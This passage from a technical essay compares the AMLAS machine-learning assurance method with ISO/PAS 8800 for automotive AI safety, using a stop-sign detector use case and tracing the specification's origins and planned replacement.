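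The translation itself should fail sooner, because ISO/PAS 8800 requires a justification that the refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the allocated ones. Hawkins offers only the 2025 paper's argument about SR3, which leaves SR1 and SR2 without support.

Changes in wording make two requirements less clear. SR1 applies to "any stop sign" in the 2025 paper but to "stop signs" in the use case, and the plural makes it easier to pool the frames from all signs. SR2 now says that where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits false detections in up to 99% of frames, although the intended limit must be fewer than 1%.

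Hawkins also places image pre-processing inside the AI system. This software may reject frames that are too dark or noisy, so the team has to decide whether rejected frames count as misses. If it rejects 10% of the frames that contain a sign, and the detector finds the sign in 96% of the rest, the car gets a correct detection in only 86.4% of all frames that contain a sign. A test on only the accepted frames would give a detection rate of 96% and pass.

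### What the data evidence leaves out

The use case has several gaps in its data evidence. It requires equal numbers of every sign in the British traffic sign regulations, which define hundreds, but its German data set has only 43 classes. A table that should show how the pictures are distributed lists rain, fog and glare with dashes instead of counts, and omits ambient light, hidden signs and damaged signs. Hawkins reports that too few pictures showed heavy rain, but a reviewer could not check this from the table.

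AMLAS's lack of a dataset safety analysis matters more. Clause 11 requires the team to look for weaknesses in the data, their causes and their possible effects on safety, then choose countermeasures. If engineers started from SR2 and asked what missing data could make the detector report signs that aren't there, they would probably notice that no data requirement calls for pictures without road signs, the omission described under Stage 3. AMLAS teams could find this in an expert review, but the method does not tell them to work backwards from a possible failure.

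This is a good reason to add the analysis to AMLAS Stage 3. The use case lists the analysis as a required work product but does not carry it out, so it does not test whether the addition would work. Hawkins states that the example does not address every requirement in the specification.

Fog is a better example of what the specification adds. In the use case, as in the 2025 paper, the detector meets MLR1 only up to a haze level of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to tell the developers of the larger system when the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space. Those developers could then restrict the car to lighter fog, as Hawkins suggests. Under the 2025 version of AMLAS, which dropped the error log, this limit could be recorded only in a test report that the designers of the braking system never read.

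### Management, safety analysis and tools

ISO/PAS 8800 treats some subjects separately that AMLAS spreads across its stages, such as safety management. When a model fails in fog and the team wants to relax a requirement, AMLAS calls for a justification but does not assign the decision to anyone. Clause 7 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety management, and a carmaker would use it with the management rules in ISO 26262, which include independent reviews. For a company with many suppliers, these rules are an advantage over AMLAS, which was written for one component.

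Clause 13 makes safety analysis an activity in its own right. An annex demonstrates System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers draw how the parts of a system control one another, identify unsafe commands and look for their causes. In the stop-sign car, one unsafe command would be to keep driving towards the junction. The detector might have missed the sign. The car could also have discarded a sign that the detector had found, because Hawkins mentions that its object database has a limited capacity, which could fill up at a busy junction. Better training would not prevent this second failure, and an AMLAS team would depend on the separate hazard analysis to find it.

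The clause on tools fills a clearer gap in AMLAS. Suppose a labelling tool exports every box eight pixels too far to the left, which is half the width of a distant sign 16 pixels wide. The detector learns the error from the training labels, and its test scores remain high because the test labels contain the same error. Staff who check a sample inside the tool see the boxes in the right places. AMLAS asks developers to record and justify their choice of tools, but its patterns contain no claim that would lead someone to look for this fault.

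The specification also leaves a gap here by excluding specific guidance for software tools that use AI. In the use case, the team uses one such tool, generative AI, to add rain and glare to its pictures, and checks a random sample of the results. That check does not replace the comparison on real pictures described under Stage 3.

The specification's sections on operation cover collecting field data, evaluating the risks found in it, retraining the model and approving the new version. They also cover re-evaluating the assurance argument at regular intervals, on which AMLAS gives little guidance. A company could use AMLAS to write the first argument and Clause 14 to plan how to maintain it.

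ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope than AMLAS but does not always give enough guidance. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers large language models in vehicles, which are outside AMLAS's main scope. It uses GSN to argue for two controls on the hazard of delayed steering, and finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these models. One of its concerns is value alignment (whether a model pursues what people want), which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections.

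### Did AMLAS influence the specification?

York says that AMLAS supported the development of ISO/PAS 8800, and the dates are consistent with this. On its *Road vehicles* page, the German standards body DIN lists the project's start date as 10 September 2021, seven months after York published AMLAS.

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 are also connected through people. Hawkins belongs to the BSI mirror committee, which represents the UK's views to the ISO subcommittee responsible for the specification. The recruitment site AcademicJobs says that Simon Burton led the development of ISO/PAS 8800 and chairs the ISO working group on AI in road vehicles. It also lists the York lane-keeping study from Stage 2 among his publications. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy distributes a report on automated driving that Burton wrote with John McDermid, who led the programme that produced AMLAS.

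The text of ISO/PAS 8800 gives weaker support for a link to AMLAS. Its introduction explains how the specification relates to five other publications, all from ISO alone or jointly with its sister organisation IEC, but not to AMLAS. The free preview ends before the bibliography, so it doesn't show whether the specification cites AMLAS. Both documents use assurance claim points, but Hawkins and Kelly's group had published that method in 2011, and the ISO working group could have taken it from that earlier work. Burton had also published on safety arguments for machine learning in cars by 2019, before AMLAS existed, so there may have been influence in both directions.

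AMLAS therefore probably had some influence on ISO/PAS 8800, but the public evidence does not link any particular clause to it. The BSI use case appeared after the specification and shows only that an AMLAS author could fit the York example into the specification.

### The replacement for ISO/PAS 8800

The specification is still in force, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO considered replacing it with a new two-part PAS but dropped the plan. ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* lists that part as abandoned on 16 March.

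On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements and a lifecycle for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at an early stage, so carmakers will have to work with the 2024 specification for some time. The new standards will probably number their clauses differently, in which case any mapping to AMLAS will need redoing.

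In June 2026, the same working group began a technical report, which DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists as ISO/AWI TR 25016. If the report includes examples from carmakers, engineers will be able to compare them with the BSI use case, which relies on one detector and one author from York.
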